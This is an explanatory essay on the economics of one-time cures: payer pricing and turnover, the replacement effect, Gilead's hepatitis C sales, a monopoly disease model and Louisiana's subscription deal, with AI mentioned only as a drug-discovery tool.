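# Would present incentives reward one-time cures found with AI?

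## How a treatment given once is priced and paid for

A one-time cure is a treatment, taken once or as one short course, that removes a disease, or the need to treat it, for years or for life. Examples include the pills that clear the hepatitis C virus in about three months and some gene therapies, which add, replace or change genetic material in a patient's cells. Most drugs for long illnesses, such as blood-pressure pills and insulin, are lifelong drugs, which control the disease only while the patient keeps taking them.

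Drug companies now use AI to look for new drugs, and the search is getting cheaper. Some of what they find could be one-time cures, but somebody still has to pay for trials in patients, win approval and persuade insurers to buy the result. If AI lowers the cost of finding a cure, will the expected payment be enough for a company to take it through trials and sell it? Even before AI, people worried that it wouldn't be, because a cured patient stops buying treatment.

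### How a drug earns money

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), a paper on the incentives behind drug trials, cites estimates that developing a successful drug costs between $161 million and $4.54 billion, including the cost of tying up the money for years. A company will develop a drug only if it expects profits at least as large as that cost.

Those profits come mostly during exclusivity, the period in which patents and drug law keep copies off the market. Rivals can still sell different drugs for the same disease, and the best of them can sell at a higher price. When exclusivity ends, the law allows generics, which are copies of chemically made drugs, and biosimilars, which are near-copies of drugs made in living cells. *Why is the market design for innovative pharmaceuticals not well understood?* describes an industry that relies on a few big sellers, whose revenue during exclusivity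 has to cover more than their own development costs.

News reports usually give a treatment's list price. The manufacturer receives the net price, what remains after rebates and discounts. In the United States the payer may be a commercial insurer, an employer that funds its own health plan, Medicare (the federal programme that covers nearly everyone from age 65) or Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes). Several of these may cover the same patient over a lifetime, which matters a good deal for cures.

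### Why a cure and a lifelong drug should earn the same

Economists' standard answer to the worry about cured patients is that a payer that buys a cure no longer has to buy the lifelong drug, so it should be willing to pay, once, the present value of the drug spending it avoids. Present value is the sum of the future payments, each discounted because money due later is worth less than money due today. If the maker of the cure can charge that much, it loses nothing by selling only once.

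A lifelong drug might cost $20,000 a year for its remaining 12 years of exclusivity, after which copies would cost $3,000 a year. If payments fall at the end of each year and are discounted at 3% a year, a payment due in *t* years is divided by 1.03 to the power *t*. Over 30 years of treatment, the 12 years at the brand price then come to about $199,000 and the 18 years of copies to about $29,000. The payer should therefore offer up to about $228,000 for a cure that would do the patient exactly as much good.

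Counting the brand price for all 30 years overstates the savings, at about $392,000 after discounting, because copies would have arrived anyway. Real payers have reason to make the opposite error and count only the savings they keep. Suppose that 15% of patients leave the payer each year for a new job or a new insurer. The payer then avoids the year-*t* payment only for the fraction 0.85 to the power *t* who are still covered, and its own savings shrink to about $86,000.

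| What the sum counts | Present value per patient |
|---|---|
| 30 years at the brand price | $392,000 |
| 12 years at the brand price, then 18 years of copies | $228,000 |
| The 12 brand-price years alone | $199,000 |
| The $228,000 stream, with 15% of patients leaving each year | $86,000 |

The gap between $228,000 and $86,000 can decide whether a project goes ahead. Ignoring manufacturing costs, a company that has to recover $1 billion needs about 4,400 patients at the higher price and about 11,600 at the lower one. Many genetic diseases have fewer than 11,600 patients whom a company could reach.

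The example covers drug spending only. In *Affordability Challenges to Value-Based Pricing* (2018), Patricia Danzon, a health economist at the Wharton School, gives a fuller formula. The most a payer should pay for a new treatment is the price of the old one, plus any savings on other care, plus the extra health multiplied by what the payer will spend on a unit of health. Amounts for all later years are discounted and added in. The usual unit of health is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year in full health. By this formula, a cure that works better than the drug it replaces should sell for more than $228,000.

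### Where the argument can fail

A one-time treatment is billed all at once, so a payer with 1,000 of the patients in the example would owe $228 million in a single year, compared with $20 million for the lifelong drug. Danzon points out that a payer's budget is fixed in the short run, so even a treatment that is good value can force it to overspend or cut something else. The strain is worst for small payers. BenefitsPRO (2026), a trade publication on employee benefits, reports that one seven-figure claim could be a double-digit percentage of a small plan's yearly spending. Small employers usually buy stop-loss insurance, which covers claims above a set amount, and Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the system can absorb gene therapies as long as such protections remain. But those protections may not remain. Jagt and colleagues (2026), in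 *Emerging Threats to Cell and Gene Therapy Access*, describe stop-loss terms that encourage employers to exclude gene therapies, which employers who fund their own plans are often free to do.

The total cost is small, at least for now. EBRI's *Employee Benefit Research Institute Study Finds Cell and Gene Therapy Use Remains* (2026) put use of these therapies in employer plans at 9.2 per 100,000 people in 2022. Witsken (2026), in *Cell, Gene Therapy Costs Strain Smaller, Community-Based Health Plans*, argues for a single national pool to share the risk. Shaw (2026), in *Experts Pitch National Risk Pool to Fund Gene Therapy Access*, reports early modelling that puts the cost of covering sickle cell gene therapy at about 11 cents per member per month. For rare diseases, the problem is mostly that the whole cost falls on whichever plan covers the patient. A cure for a common disease would be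 different, because the cost of millions of treatments in one year would be large even if spread across the largest possible pool.

Payer turnover reduces the payer's savings more, and the 15% rate in the example is somewhat low. *Trends in Disenrollment and Reenrollment Within US Commercial Health Insurance Plans, 2006-2018* (Fang, Frean and colleagues, 2022) followed three million members of Anthem, one of the largest US insurers, and found that 21.5% left each year. At that rate, the payer's own savings in the example fall to about $62,000. Only 25% of members were still continuously enrolled after five years, but the figure rises to 35% when members who left and came back are counted, so an insurer that ignores returning members underestimates what a cure would save it. Some markets turn over much faster. *Assessment of Churn in Coverage Among California's Health Insurance Marketplace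 Enrollees* (Wolf, Slosar and Menashe, 2022) found a median stay of 14 months.

In interviews for *Insurance Switching and Mismatch Between the Costs and Benefits of New Technologies* (2017), medical directors at large commercial insurers said they expect patients who leave after an expensive treatment to be roughly balanced by patients who arrive after a competitor has paid for one. That seems right on average, provided that all insurers pay for the cure. But an insurer that refuses to cover the cure still receives patients whom its competitors have cured, so it has an incentive to refuse. This is why RAND's *Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in Health Care* treats high-cost cures as a free-rider problem.

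Insurers' gains and losses from switching also don't balance out when everybody moves in the same direction, as Americans do when they join Medicare at 65. *Insurance Switching* models two such cases. In the first, a commercial insurer that pays for a highly effective hepatitis C treatment loses about $15,000 per patient, while Medicare gains nearly $3,000 because it avoids the cost of later liver cancers and transplants. In the second, a gene therapy cures beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, at age two, and children on Medicaid move to private insurance at 21. Medicaid pays the whole cost of treatment, and commercial insurers gain $120,661 per child.

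Several economists have proposed paying for cures in instalments, as with a mortgage. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes Mark Trusheim of MIT, who says that insurers are "used to paying rent for health". *Buying cures versus renting health*, by Montazerhodjat, Weinstock and Lo, proposes a loan to the patient. Danzon doubts that instalments between insurers and manufacturers would work in a country with many competing insurers. The insurer that signs the contract has an incentive to keep its own payments low and leave the rest to whoever covers the patient next. Later insurers never agreed to the deal and would rather avoid patients who carry a debt. If payments stop, the manufacturer can't repossess a gene therapy as a bank repossesses a house. One fix, which would make the cure much like a lifelong drug, is to design the therapy so that it works only while the patient takes a regular pill.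 Danzon considers this option and notes that it would add cost and technical risk.

Doubt about durability, meaning how long the effect lasts, lowers the price that a careful payer will offer. A payer can stop buying a lifelong drug that no longer works, but it has already paid for a cure by the time the effect fades. In WHYY's *Are financial incentives holding back cures?*, the health economist Jason Shafrin describes a payer that buys decades of benefit and gets six or seven years. In the worked example, seven years of avoided spending are worth about $125,000, so a payer that had spent $228,000 would lose more than $100,000. Trials rarely last long enough to establish durability before launch.

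A present value per patient leaves out the number of patients. When a cure arrives for a slowly progressing disease, the people already ill usually far outnumber those who fall ill each year. Sales are high while this backlog lasts and then drop. If the disease is infectious, each cure also prevents some new cases. Goldman Sachs analysts made this point in a 2018 report, quoted by WHYY, which said that one-time treatments offer "a very different outlook with regard to recurring revenue". Randall Waechter, an editor of a book on the economics of cures, told WHYY that headlines had misread the report as an argument against curing people. Revenue isn't lost because it comes early, and the analysts advised aiming at non-infectious diseases with a steady supply of new patients, such as cancer. A company that arrives second does lose sales if most of the backlog has already been cured. The backlog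 also gives payers some leverage because, as Danzon notes, they can treat the sickest patients first and let the others wait until a competing cure brings the price down.

High one-time prices can also provoke political opposition. Gilead set a list price of $84,000 for 12 weeks of its hepatitis C drug Sovaldi, and *The Future of Cures*, a brief from the USC Schaeffer Center (2017), recounts the pickets, lawsuits and Senate investigation that followed. A drug at $20,000 a year passes $84,000 before the end of its fifth year, but no single bill is that large. The brief concludes that the economics often favour the lifelong drug unless the maker of a cure can charge a very high price, which is what provokes the outcry.

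Some of the resistance to high prices is reasonable, because the present-value formula can produce absurd results. Chapman, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Does Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Overvalue Potential Cures?*, applied it to a hypothetical one-time treatment for people with a form of haemophilia whose existing care costs about $90 million over a lifetime. The formula gave a fair price of $86 million. The cure had inherited the price of the drug it replaced. Chapman and colleagues also raise a question of fairness. With an ordinary drug the manufacturer takes most of the gain at first, and the health system takes it once copies arrive. Copies of a gene therapy may never arrive, and then the manufacturer keeps everything. They tried several ways of dividing the gain:

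- Counting at most $150,000 of savings a year brought the haemophilia price down to $3.6 million.
- Giving the manufacturer half the savings brought it to about $41 million.
- Crediting the manufacturer with only 12 years of average savings, as a stand-in for exclusivity, brought it to $12.9 million.

The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), the non-profit organisation where this work began, judges whether the prices of US drugs match their benefits. ICER's *Adapted Value Assessment Methods for High-Impact “Single and Short-Term Therapies” (SSTs)* (2022) sets out when an analysis with shared savings may count towards its suggested prices. ICER's prices are advisory, but the rule matters. In the worked example, a half share would cut the cure's price from $228,000 to $114,000, and the 12-year rule would cut it to about $91,000. The lifelong drug would still bring its maker $199,000.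 The National Pharmaceutical Council (NPC) made the same complaint about the 12-year version, arguing that a cure for Alzheimer's disease given to a 50-year-old might save little for 15 years, so the rule would tilt research towards ongoing treatment. NPC is funded by the industry and has an obvious interest in the matter, but the arithmetic supports its complaint.

### What works in a cure's favour

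At the full $228,000, the cure earns $29,000 more than the lifelong drug would, because its maker also collects what would have gone to the makers of copies. The cure also brings in its money early, which widens the gap when future income is discounted at a higher rate. Payers in the example discount at 3%, but investors in drug companies expect a higher return. At 10% a year, the 12 remaining years of the lifelong drug are worth only about $136,000 to its maker today.

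Early payment also removes the risk that, over 12 years, a better drug will appear or a court will strike down the patent. New drugs push down the prices of older ones even when they aren't direct copies. A study of US prices from 1997 to 2017, described by Columbia Business School, found that a new drug's entry lowers the price of older generics in the same chemical class. The seller of a lifelong drug faces these risks every year, while the seller of a cure has already been paid for the patients it has treated.

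Patients also stop taking their drugs. If 10% of them stopped each year, the lifelong drug in the example would bring in about $111,000 per patient over its 12 years instead of $199,000. A payer that bought the cure would then avoid less drug spending, which is a reason to pay less for it. But patients who stop treatment fall ill again, and in Danzon's formula the health that the cure preserves for them adds to its price.

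### Incumbents, newcomers and the hidden cure

How much a company gains from selling a cure depends on whether it already sells the lifelong drug that the cure would replace. Suppose the cure sells for the full $228,000. A newcomer with no other product gains $228,000 per patient. The incumbent gives up $199,000 from its existing drug, so it gains only $29,000, out of which it has to pay for the trials. At the $86,000 that a payer with high turnover might offer, the newcomer still gains $86,000, while the incumbent loses $113,000 on every patient it cures. Economists call this the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962.

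Companies do hold back new products to protect sales of old ones. *Cannibalization, Competition, and New Product Introductions* (Chu, Dasgupta and Ma, 2025) studied what happens when a maker of generics files a legal challenge to a brand-name drug's patents. The challenge threatens the old drug's future sales, so the brand company has less to lose by replacing it. The study compared each drug challenged between 2010 and 2019 with three similar drugs that had not been challenged. After a challenge, the brand company's chance of launching a new product in a given quarter rose by 2.9 percentage points, or 40.8% above the usual rate, mostly in the same area of medicine. The new products had been ready, or nearly so. The challenges did not affect when companies won approval for new drugs, and the average gap between approval and launch was about a year and a half. This is evidence that companies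 delay launches, but the study did not look at cures in particular.

Companies sometimes buy a competitor's project and drop it. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, tracked more than 16,000 drug projects and found that a project was 23.4% less likely to continue if its buyer already had a drug of the same type for the same kind of disease. They estimate that companies made between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample to shut down a future competitor. In one case, Questcor, which had the only drug of its kind for infantile spasms, bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor and did not develop it. The effect was concentrated in markets with few competitors and among buyers whose own patents had a long time left to run, where the replacement effect should be strongest.

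Competition can still make it worth launching a cure, though many people suspect companies of hiding them. In Iowa State University's *Hiding a Cure For Cancer or a Treatment?*, an economist answering a reader's question grants that a company controlling every treatment for a disease might hold back a cure. When there are several competitors, a company that launches a cure replaces its own sales but also takes its competitors'. If four companies each had a quarter of the patients in the worked example, one that won the whole market with a cure priced at $86,000 would collect that amount from every patient and give up, on average, about $50,000. Secrecy is also hard to keep up. A company hiding a cure can't patent it, because patents are public, so it has no protection if the secret leaks or somebody else finds the same cure.

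Evidence suggests that established drug companies are slower to launch products that would replace their own, and that they occasionally buy a threatening project and stop developing it, usually well before anyone knows whether it works. Many possible cures are dropped because no company expects to be paid enough for them. Jeff Marrazzo ran Spark, which spent $400 million on a gene therapy for a retinal disease. Healthcare Economist quotes his explanation for the shortage of cures: "It's not because there are bad actors." Cheaper discovery should make suppression even harder. If several companies can find the same candidate, an established company that shelves it has to expect that a newcomer with no older drug to protect will take it into trials.

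## Hepatitis C drugs and their falling sales

People who doubt that cures can be profitable usually point to hepatitis C. Gilead's drugs for the disease cure nearly everyone who takes them, but sales fell from $19.1 billion in 2015 to less than a fifth of that within three years.

### The disease, the drug and the price

Hepatitis C is a virus that spreads through blood, most often when people share needles. About a quarter of those who catch it clear it without treatment. In the rest it slowly scars the liver, which can lead to liver failure or cancer, and symptoms may take years to appear. *Subscriptions to Prescriptions* (Flynn, Lemont and Willage, 2025) cites estimates that as many as four million Americans carry the virus and that up to 40% of them don't know it. Infection takes about 12.5 years off the life expectancy of a 20-year-old.

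The older treatment for hepatitis C, interferon with ribavirin, often failed and could cause depression and fatigue. In December 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved sofosbuvir, which blocks the enzyme that the virus uses to copy itself. Gilead sold it as Sovaldi. Gilead's later pills, Harvoni (2014) and Epclusa (2016), combine sofosbuvir with a drug that attacks a second viral protein. Doctors count patients as cured if they have no detectable virus 12 weeks after treatment ends. In most trials, the Epclusa combination cured 95% to 99% of patients. The rate was above 85% even among patients with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) or an earlier failed treatment.

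Gilead acquired sofosbuvir by buying its developer, Pharmasset, in 2012, before anyone knew whether regulators would approve the drug. It paid $11.1 billion, more than its revenue for that year, and borrowed more than half of the purchase price. Gilead mainly made HIV drugs and had no older hepatitis C drug whose sales a cure would reduce, so it had little reason to hold one back. It later set the $84,000 list price that provoked an outcry.

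### Why Medicaid programmes rationed the cure

About 3.5 million Americans had hepatitis C in 2014. Flynn and colleagues calculate that treating all of them at about $80,000 each would have cost $280 billion, or 56% of that year's Medicaid budget. This overstates the burden on Medicaid, because many of those patients had other insurance and Medicaid seldom paid the list price. In 2015 rebates and other deductions took 36% off Gilead's gross sales across all its drugs, and the share was larger for its hepatitis C drugs. A 36% discount brings the $84,000 course down to about $54,000. At that price, a state would still have owed $540 million to treat 10,000 Medicaid patients, most of it as soon as they sought treatment.

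Most state programmes therefore limited the drugs to patients with the most advanced disease and to those not using drugs or alcohol. Treating the sickest first makes sense for a payer that is short of cash. The estimates that Flynn and colleagues cite put the yearly cost of hepatitis C care at $10,000 at the low end and more than $46,000 for adults with end-stage liver disease. A $54,000 cure pays for itself in little more than a year for the sickest patients, but takes over five years at the lower figure. But the limits had the perverse result that patients had to become seriously ill before they qualified, and cirrhosis can't be reversed.

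The rule against covering drug users is harder to defend. Shared needles are the main route of infection, so the rule excluded the people whose cure would have prevented the most new cases, though a state might reasonably worry about paying twice for patients who caught the virus again. The rule also gave doctors less reason to test patients they could not treat. States later relaxed most of these limits after lobbying and lawsuits, and in 2019 Louisiana agreed to pay a capped sum for unlimited treatment.

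The cure was good value even at high prices, by most estimates, but states could not fit the bill into a single year's budget.

### Gilead's sales, year by year

The figures below are worldwide and net of rebates.

| Year | Gilead's hepatitis C sales | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $12.4 billion | Sovaldi's first full year |
| 2015 | $19.1 billion | Harvoni's first full year |
| 2016 | $14.8 billion | Fewer patients start treatment; Japan cuts prices by 32% |
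| 2017 | $9.1 billion | More competition, fewer patients |
| 2018 | $3.7 billion | Lower net prices, more competition, fewer patients |
| 2019 | $2.9 billion | Mainly lower net prices |

The COVID-19 pandemic depressed sales further in 2020, and they later recovered only a little. Gilead sold $439 million of hepatitis C drugs in the last quarter of 2022, up 12% on a year earlier but below the $630 million it sold in the same quarter of 2019 (Gilead 2020). The company now reports Harvoni and Sovaldi together with drugs for other liver diseases, so only the sales of Epclusa and its generic version can still be compared across years. Those sales fell from $1.60 billion in 2024 to $1.27 billion in 2025 (Gilead 2026). Hepatitis C sales were still falling in the second quarter of 2026.

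### Three causes of the fall

Gilead says its hepatitis C revenue depends on the number of patients starting treatment, the net price, its market share and the length of treatment. The patient backlog and the rate of new infections determine how many people start, while competitors affect price and market share. Many patients moved from 12 or 24 weeks of pills to 8, and prices for all regimens drifted towards the 8-week price.

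Suppose a million people have a disease when a cure arrives, 30,000 more fall ill each year, and a quarter of untreated patients take the cure each year. The company sells 250,000 courses in the first year. That leaves 750,000 patients, and new cases bring the total to 780,000, so it sells 195,000 courses in the second year. As the backlog shrinks, sales keep falling toward 30,000 a year, the number of new cases.

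If the disease is infectious, new cases should fall as the number of carriers falls. The third column assumes that new cases each year equal 3% of those still untreated, which is also 30,000 at the start. The last column shows how many people would be taking a lifelong drug if the patients in the second column had started one instead and stayed on it.

| Year | Courses sold, steady new cases | Courses sold, new cases fall with the backlog | Patients on a lifelong drug |
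|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 195,000 | 195,000 | 445,000 |
| 3 | 154,000 | 152,000 | 599,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 93,000 | 821,000 |
| 10 | 47,000 | 27,000 | 1,130,000 |

Sales of the cure fall by 60% in four years, even with no new rivals or price changes, while the number of patients on the lifelong drug more than triples. Whether the disease is infectious makes almost no difference at first, but it matters after a decade or so, when the company would otherwise depend on new cases for sales.

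Gilead's record fits this pattern for the first two or three years. The number of Americans starting Harvoni peaked in the first half of 2015, within nine months of its approval, because many patients had been waiting for a better drug. Sales in Japan rose and fell even more sharply. Gilead launched there in 2015 and sold $2.5 billion in 2016, despite the price cut, then $692 million in 2017.

But Gilead still had many infected people left to treat. Flynn and colleagues cite an estimate that only 15% of Americans with hepatitis C had received the new drugs after five years. The group that shrank quickly was patients who were diagnosed, wanted treatment and had a payer willing to cover it. The rest were undiagnosed or denied coverage by their insurers. A company planning a cure should therefore count the patients it can reach, who may be far fewer than those who have the disease.

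Competition explains much of the later fall. Flynn and colleagues studied what Medicaid paid for ten hepatitis C drugs and found that newer drugs generally cost less and that the cheaper ones gained sales quickly. AbbVie's Mavyret and Merck's Zepatier undercut the older drugs and sold well, while drugs priced at or above the older ones, such as Viekira, sold poorly. By 2019 three manufacturers were left, and list prices had fallen by as much as 70%. Gilead had started selling its own generic version of Epclusa through a subsidiary. In the example, the company sells about 123,000 courses in the fourth year, which would bring in $6.1 billion at $50,000 each. If rivals take half the patients and halve the price, its revenue is $1.5 billion.

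All this happened while Gilead's US patents were still in force. Rivals could compete because they had different molecules with their own patents. Cures may be especially vulnerable to this kind of competition. Patients doing well on a lifelong drug have a reason to stay on it, but a cure is always sold to new patients, and a payer can send all of them to the cheapest supplier.

There is little sign that a drop in new infections contributed much to the falling sales, at least in the United States. The number of infected Americans stayed roughly flat from 2013 to 2020, according to the studies that Flynn and colleagues cite. Since the drugs were curing some infected people and others were dying, new infections must have roughly replaced those cases. Rationing of the drugs probably helped keep the virus circulating.

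### The Goldman Sachs note

In the Goldman Sachs report, "The Genome Revolution", sent to the bank's clients in April 2018, analysts asked whether curing patients was "a sustainable business model". They wrote mostly about gene therapy and gene editing, but used hepatitis C as a warning that a cure reduces the number of patients left to buy it. According to *Is Curing Patients Good for Business?* (Straube, 2018), they reported that sales had peaked at $12.5 billion in 2015 and expected them to drop below $4 billion. The peak matches Gilead's US sales of Harvoni and Sovaldi, and worldwide sales that year were about 50% higher. The forecast was sound, since even worldwide sales came to only $3.7 billion in 2018.

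Besides recommending diseases with a steady supply of new patients, the analysts suggested choosing diseases common enough to repay the investment. Their third suggestion, quoted in Boing Boing's *Goldman Sachs report* (2018), was to launch new cures fast enough to "offset the declining revenue trajectory of prior assets".

These are sensible suggestions for smoothing a company's revenue. Steady new cases keep sales from falling below a certain level, as in the second column of the example, though a disease with no backlog would also lack the early surge in sales that made Gilead rich. Launching cures in quick succession should become easier if AI makes candidates cheaper to find. But smooth revenue matters mostly to investors who already own the company. A company deciding whether to start a project needs to know whether all the sales over time will repay the cost, even if they are uneven.

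### A large reward, paid early

Gilead sold about $62 billion of hepatitis C drugs from 2014 to 2019, after paying $11.1 billion for Pharmasset. Sales in 2014 alone exceeded the purchase price.

The comparison leaves out what Gilead spent on trials, manufacturing and marketing. Gilead does not track research spending by disease, so nobody outside the company can work out the exact profit. But from 2014 to 2016, its operating costs for every drug it sold or was developing, including those for HIV, came to $32.8 billion, or $43.9 billion with the Pharmasset purchase. Hepatitis C sales over those three years were $46.4 billion, enough to cover all of this with about $2.5 billion left before interest and tax.

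The six years of sales were worth about $48 billion at the start of 2014, discounted at the 10% rate used earlier for investors in drug companies. A drug taken for life, with 12 years of exclusivity, would need sales of about $7.1 billion every year to be worth the same. Truvada, Gilead's best-selling HIV drug in 2016, had sales of $3.6 billion that year.

Comparing hepatitis C with Gilead's HIV business as a whole gives Goldman's view more support. Patients take HIV drugs for life. From 2014 to 2017 those drugs brought Gilead about $49 billion (including some sales for hepatitis B), less than the $55 billion from hepatitis C. HIV sales then overtook hepatitis C sales, reaching $16.4 billion in 2019 and $20.8 billion in 2025, when the Epclusa line brought in $1.27 billion. Lifelong treatment did give Gilead a lasting business, but that took a long series of new HIV drugs, each replacing an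 older one. For hepatitis C, one $11.1 billion purchase gave Gilead most of what it needed.

Gilead's shares reached $123 in the second quarter of 2015 and fell as low as $71 in the last quarter of 2016, though the company earned $13.5 billion that year. Investors who bought near the top had paid for sales that were about to fall. Analysts therefore have good reason to warn clients about cures, but the fall in the share price is a poor reason to think that developing one was a mistake.

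Other cures may not sell as well as Gilead's. Gilead had a very large backlog of patients waiting for treatment, the older treatment was unpleasant, and it had little competition in its first year. The companies that followed found fewer waiting patients and lower prices. A cure for a disease with 5,000 patients could not match Gilead's sales unless its price were far higher.

### Could a company profit from keeping a disease alive?

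The model in *Market Structure and Communicable Diseases* (Mechoulan, 2005) supports a darker suspicion than Goldman's, that a company with the only treatment for an infectious disease will avoid wiping it out. Mechoulan built on earlier work about vaccines by Geoffard and Philipson.

In the model, people differ in how much they value being healthy, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. A sick person buys the treatment if that value exceeds the price *p*, so a share 1 − *p* of the sick buy it and can't pass the disease on. The remaining share *p* recover by themselves but infect people first, and anybody can catch the disease again. If *r* is the share of the population that is sick and *g* is the speed of spread, the share that is sick in the next period is *g* × *r* × *p*, so a higher price now leads to more potential customers later.

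Each course costs the company *c* to make. A monopolist that cared only about today's profit would charge (1 + *c*)/2. One that looks a period ahead charges more. If it values next period's profit at a fraction *d* of today's, Mechoulan's formula gives a first-period price of

½ × [1 + *c* + *d* × *g* × (1 − *c*)²/4].

With a cost of 0.1, a speed of 2 and a *d* of 0.95, the short-sighted price is 0.55, and 45% of the sick buy the treatment. The far-sighted price is about 0.74, and 26% buy it.

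To model many periods, Mechoulan replaces *g* with *g* × (1 − *r*), so that the disease spreads more slowly when more people are already sick, and solves the model by computer. The monopolist typically settles at a price that leaves the disease circulating for good, because lower prices leave fewer people to treat. With the same numbers as before, about a third of the population stays infected at a constant price of 0.74 and about 9% at 0.55, while the disease dies out below 0.5. A social planner, who counts the health of future patients as a benefit, usually sets the price below cost and eradicates the disease within a few periods. The planner accepts lasting infection only when treatment is expensive, when it cares little about the future, or when the disease spreads too fast to control.

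Competition greatly weakens the result. Under perfect competition the price falls to the cost of production, which is 0.1 in this example, well below the 0.5 at which the disease dies out. Mechoulan does not model a market with two or three sellers, but if one of three equal companies sells an extra course today, it keeps the whole profit on that course and bears only about a third of the lost future sales. Losing exclusivity has a similar effect. Mechoulan's simulations assume a single seller for all 50 periods, but a company whose patents expire in ten years gains nothing from infections that will bring customers to generic manufacturers.

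The model also fits hepatitis C poorly. Mechoulan was thinking of illnesses such as colds and strep throat, which clear up without treatment. Most people with hepatitis C don't recover on their own, so a patient Gilead failed to treat one year was still a possible customer the next. In the model, patients pay for themselves and all face the same price, while Gilead negotiated different prices with insurers, states and countries. Gilead also said it was spending money on getting more patients diagnosed, which suggests it did not want the infection to last.

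Still, the outcome in the first few years looked rather like the model's. The price was high, the poorest patients went without treatment, and the virus kept spreading. A high price and a fixed Medicaid budget were enough to leave those patients untreated, whether or not anyone intended it, and rivals took several years to bring the price down.

### How many people the drugs cured, and what companies did next

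If 15% of the 3.5 million infected Americans had received the drugs after five years, about 525,000 people would have been treated and roughly 500,000 cured. The true number is probably higher. Gilead's US hepatitis C sales from 2014 to 2016 were about $31 billion, enough for some 580,000 courses at $54,000 each, although some patients needed longer and more expensive courses. Even a million cures would have left most infected Americans untreated. The drugs did reach many of the sickest patients. Hepatitis C was the main diagnosis for about 30% of people joining the US liver transplant list in 2008 and about 15% in 2018.

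Companies kept investing for a few years after the first cure. Gilead replaced Sovaldi with Harvoni within a year, though this took sales from Sovaldi, and then introduced Epclusa, which works against all the main strains. Vosevi followed in 2017 for patients whom earlier drugs had not cured. Rivals introduced Zepatier and Mavyret. By then a short course of pills cured almost everyone, so new drugs had little left to improve.

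Gilead, at least, then shifted its money to other diseases. It wrote off $410 million of surplus materials and part-made stock in the last quarter of 2018, and $500 million a year later, mainly because it expected to sell fewer hepatitis C drugs. The research updates it highlighted for 2025 covered HIV, cancer and inflammatory disease, but not hepatitis C. Some of this reflects the drugs' success, because the remaining patients need a diagnosis and someone to pay for treatment more than they need a better drug.

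Gilead remained willing to invest in cures as its hepatitis C sales fell. In 2016 it spent $11.0 billion buying back its own shares, more than twice its research budget, which suggests that it had more cash than projects to spend it on. The following year, when hepatitis C sales had already fallen by half, it paid about $11.2 billion for Kite, whose main product was Yescarta, a single infusion of a patient's own immune cells, re-engineered to attack a blood cancer.

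## Subscription payments for hepatitis C drugs and antibiotics

By 2019 hepatitis C pills cost far less than they had at launch, but many state Medicaid programmes still rationed them. Louisiana and Washington State tried subscription payments, in which the state pays a fixed fee for access to a drug no matter how many patients take it.

If a course of treatment costs $25,000, a state with $35 million to spend can treat 1,400 people, and each additional patient adds a $25,000 bill that the state might not be able to pay. If the state instead pays the $35 million as a flat fee, additional patients add nothing to its drug spending, so it has a reason to look for untreated people. The manufacturer gives up little, because the pills are cheap to make, and it receives a predictable sum.

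The same kind of fee can also pay a company to have a rarely used drug ready. Doctors should use a new antibiotic sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant to it, and a company paid only for each course sold will then earn very little.

### Louisiana's deal

Both states used Medicaid's ordinary rebate system to approximate a flat fee. A pure flat fee would have needed a special waiver from federal regulators, Judy Zerzan of Washington's Health Care Authority said in an article carried by NATAP, a hepatitis and HIV news site. According to *Eliminating Hepatitis C in Louisiana* (2020), a case study from the US health department, Louisiana's Medicaid programme pays for each treatment until its spending reaches a yearly cap. After that, the manufacturer refunds the full price of every further course.

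Asegua, the Gilead subsidiary that sells the generic version of Epclusa, won the contract by competitive bidding. In return, Louisiana made its drug the only preferred one, though doctors could still prescribe a rival drug with prior approval. The deal began in July 2019, ran for five years and covered prisoners as well as Medicaid patients. *Evaluating the Medicaid Subscription-based Payment Model in Hepatitis C* (Elsisi, 2025), a University of Washington dissertation, puts the cap at $35 million a year. Louisiana had spent the same amount in 2018 to treat about 1,100 people, or nearly $32,000 each.

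The state made several other changes at about the same time. It had required most patients to have advanced liver scarring and a year of sobriety, and it removed the scarring rule for everyone in 2019. It trained more doctors to prescribe the drugs, planned an advertising campaign and began routine testing in state prisons. Medicaid also gave health officials a list of 6,500 people with a hepatitis C diagnosis who had been refused the drugs or had no record of taking them, so that staff could call these patients.

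### Prescriptions, deaths and transplants

Flynn and colleagues studied what happened next with a synthetic control, an average of other states, weighted to closely match Louisiana's record before 2019. The estimated effect is the later gap between Louisiana and this "synthetic Louisiana". They also ran an event study, which measures the gap year by year, to check that there was none before the deal. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the exercise for each comparison state as if it had signed the deal. Louisiana's gap in prescriptions was the largest of the 31.

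| Year | Medicaid prescriptions per 1,000 enrollees | Estimated effect | Rate this implies without the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.5 | – | – |
| 2019 | 4.8 | +267% | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 5.5 | +569% | 0.8 |
| 2021 | 3.7 | +447% | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 2.7 | +348% | 0.6 |

The paper's introduction also gives smaller percentages, from 270% in 2020 down to 96% in 2022, which compare the effect with Louisiana's own rate in 2018. The larger percentages are partly due to a steep fall in the comparison group. The national average stayed between 1.4 and 1.7 from 2020 to 2022, and by 2022 Louisiana was filling less than twice as many prescriptions per enrollee as the national average. That was still a big change for a state that had been below average every year from 2014 to 2018. Louisiana's prescriptions also halved between 2020 and 2022, although the drug was free beyond the cap, probably because the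 state had already treated the patients who were easiest to find, as Gilead had in its first years.

Flynn and colleagues calculate that Louisiana treated 30,259 people in four years, or 67% of an estimated 44,900 cases. That number is probably too high, because it seems to count prescriptions, and a patient usually fills two or three per course. Medicaid paid an average of $7,717 per prescription for generic Epclusa, about a third of the $24,000 list price for 12 weeks. They also estimate one death avoided for every 85 prescriptions and 300 to 400 deaths avoided in all, which implies about 30,000 prescriptions. At two or three prescriptions each, the state treated between 10,000 and 15,000 Medicaid patients, or 22% to 34% of its cases, plus some prisoners who aren't in the Medicaid data. The capped fee would then come to between $9,000 and $14,000 per patient over the four years. This is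 a weaker result than the published one, but the state still treated at least twice as many people a year as in 2018 for the same money.

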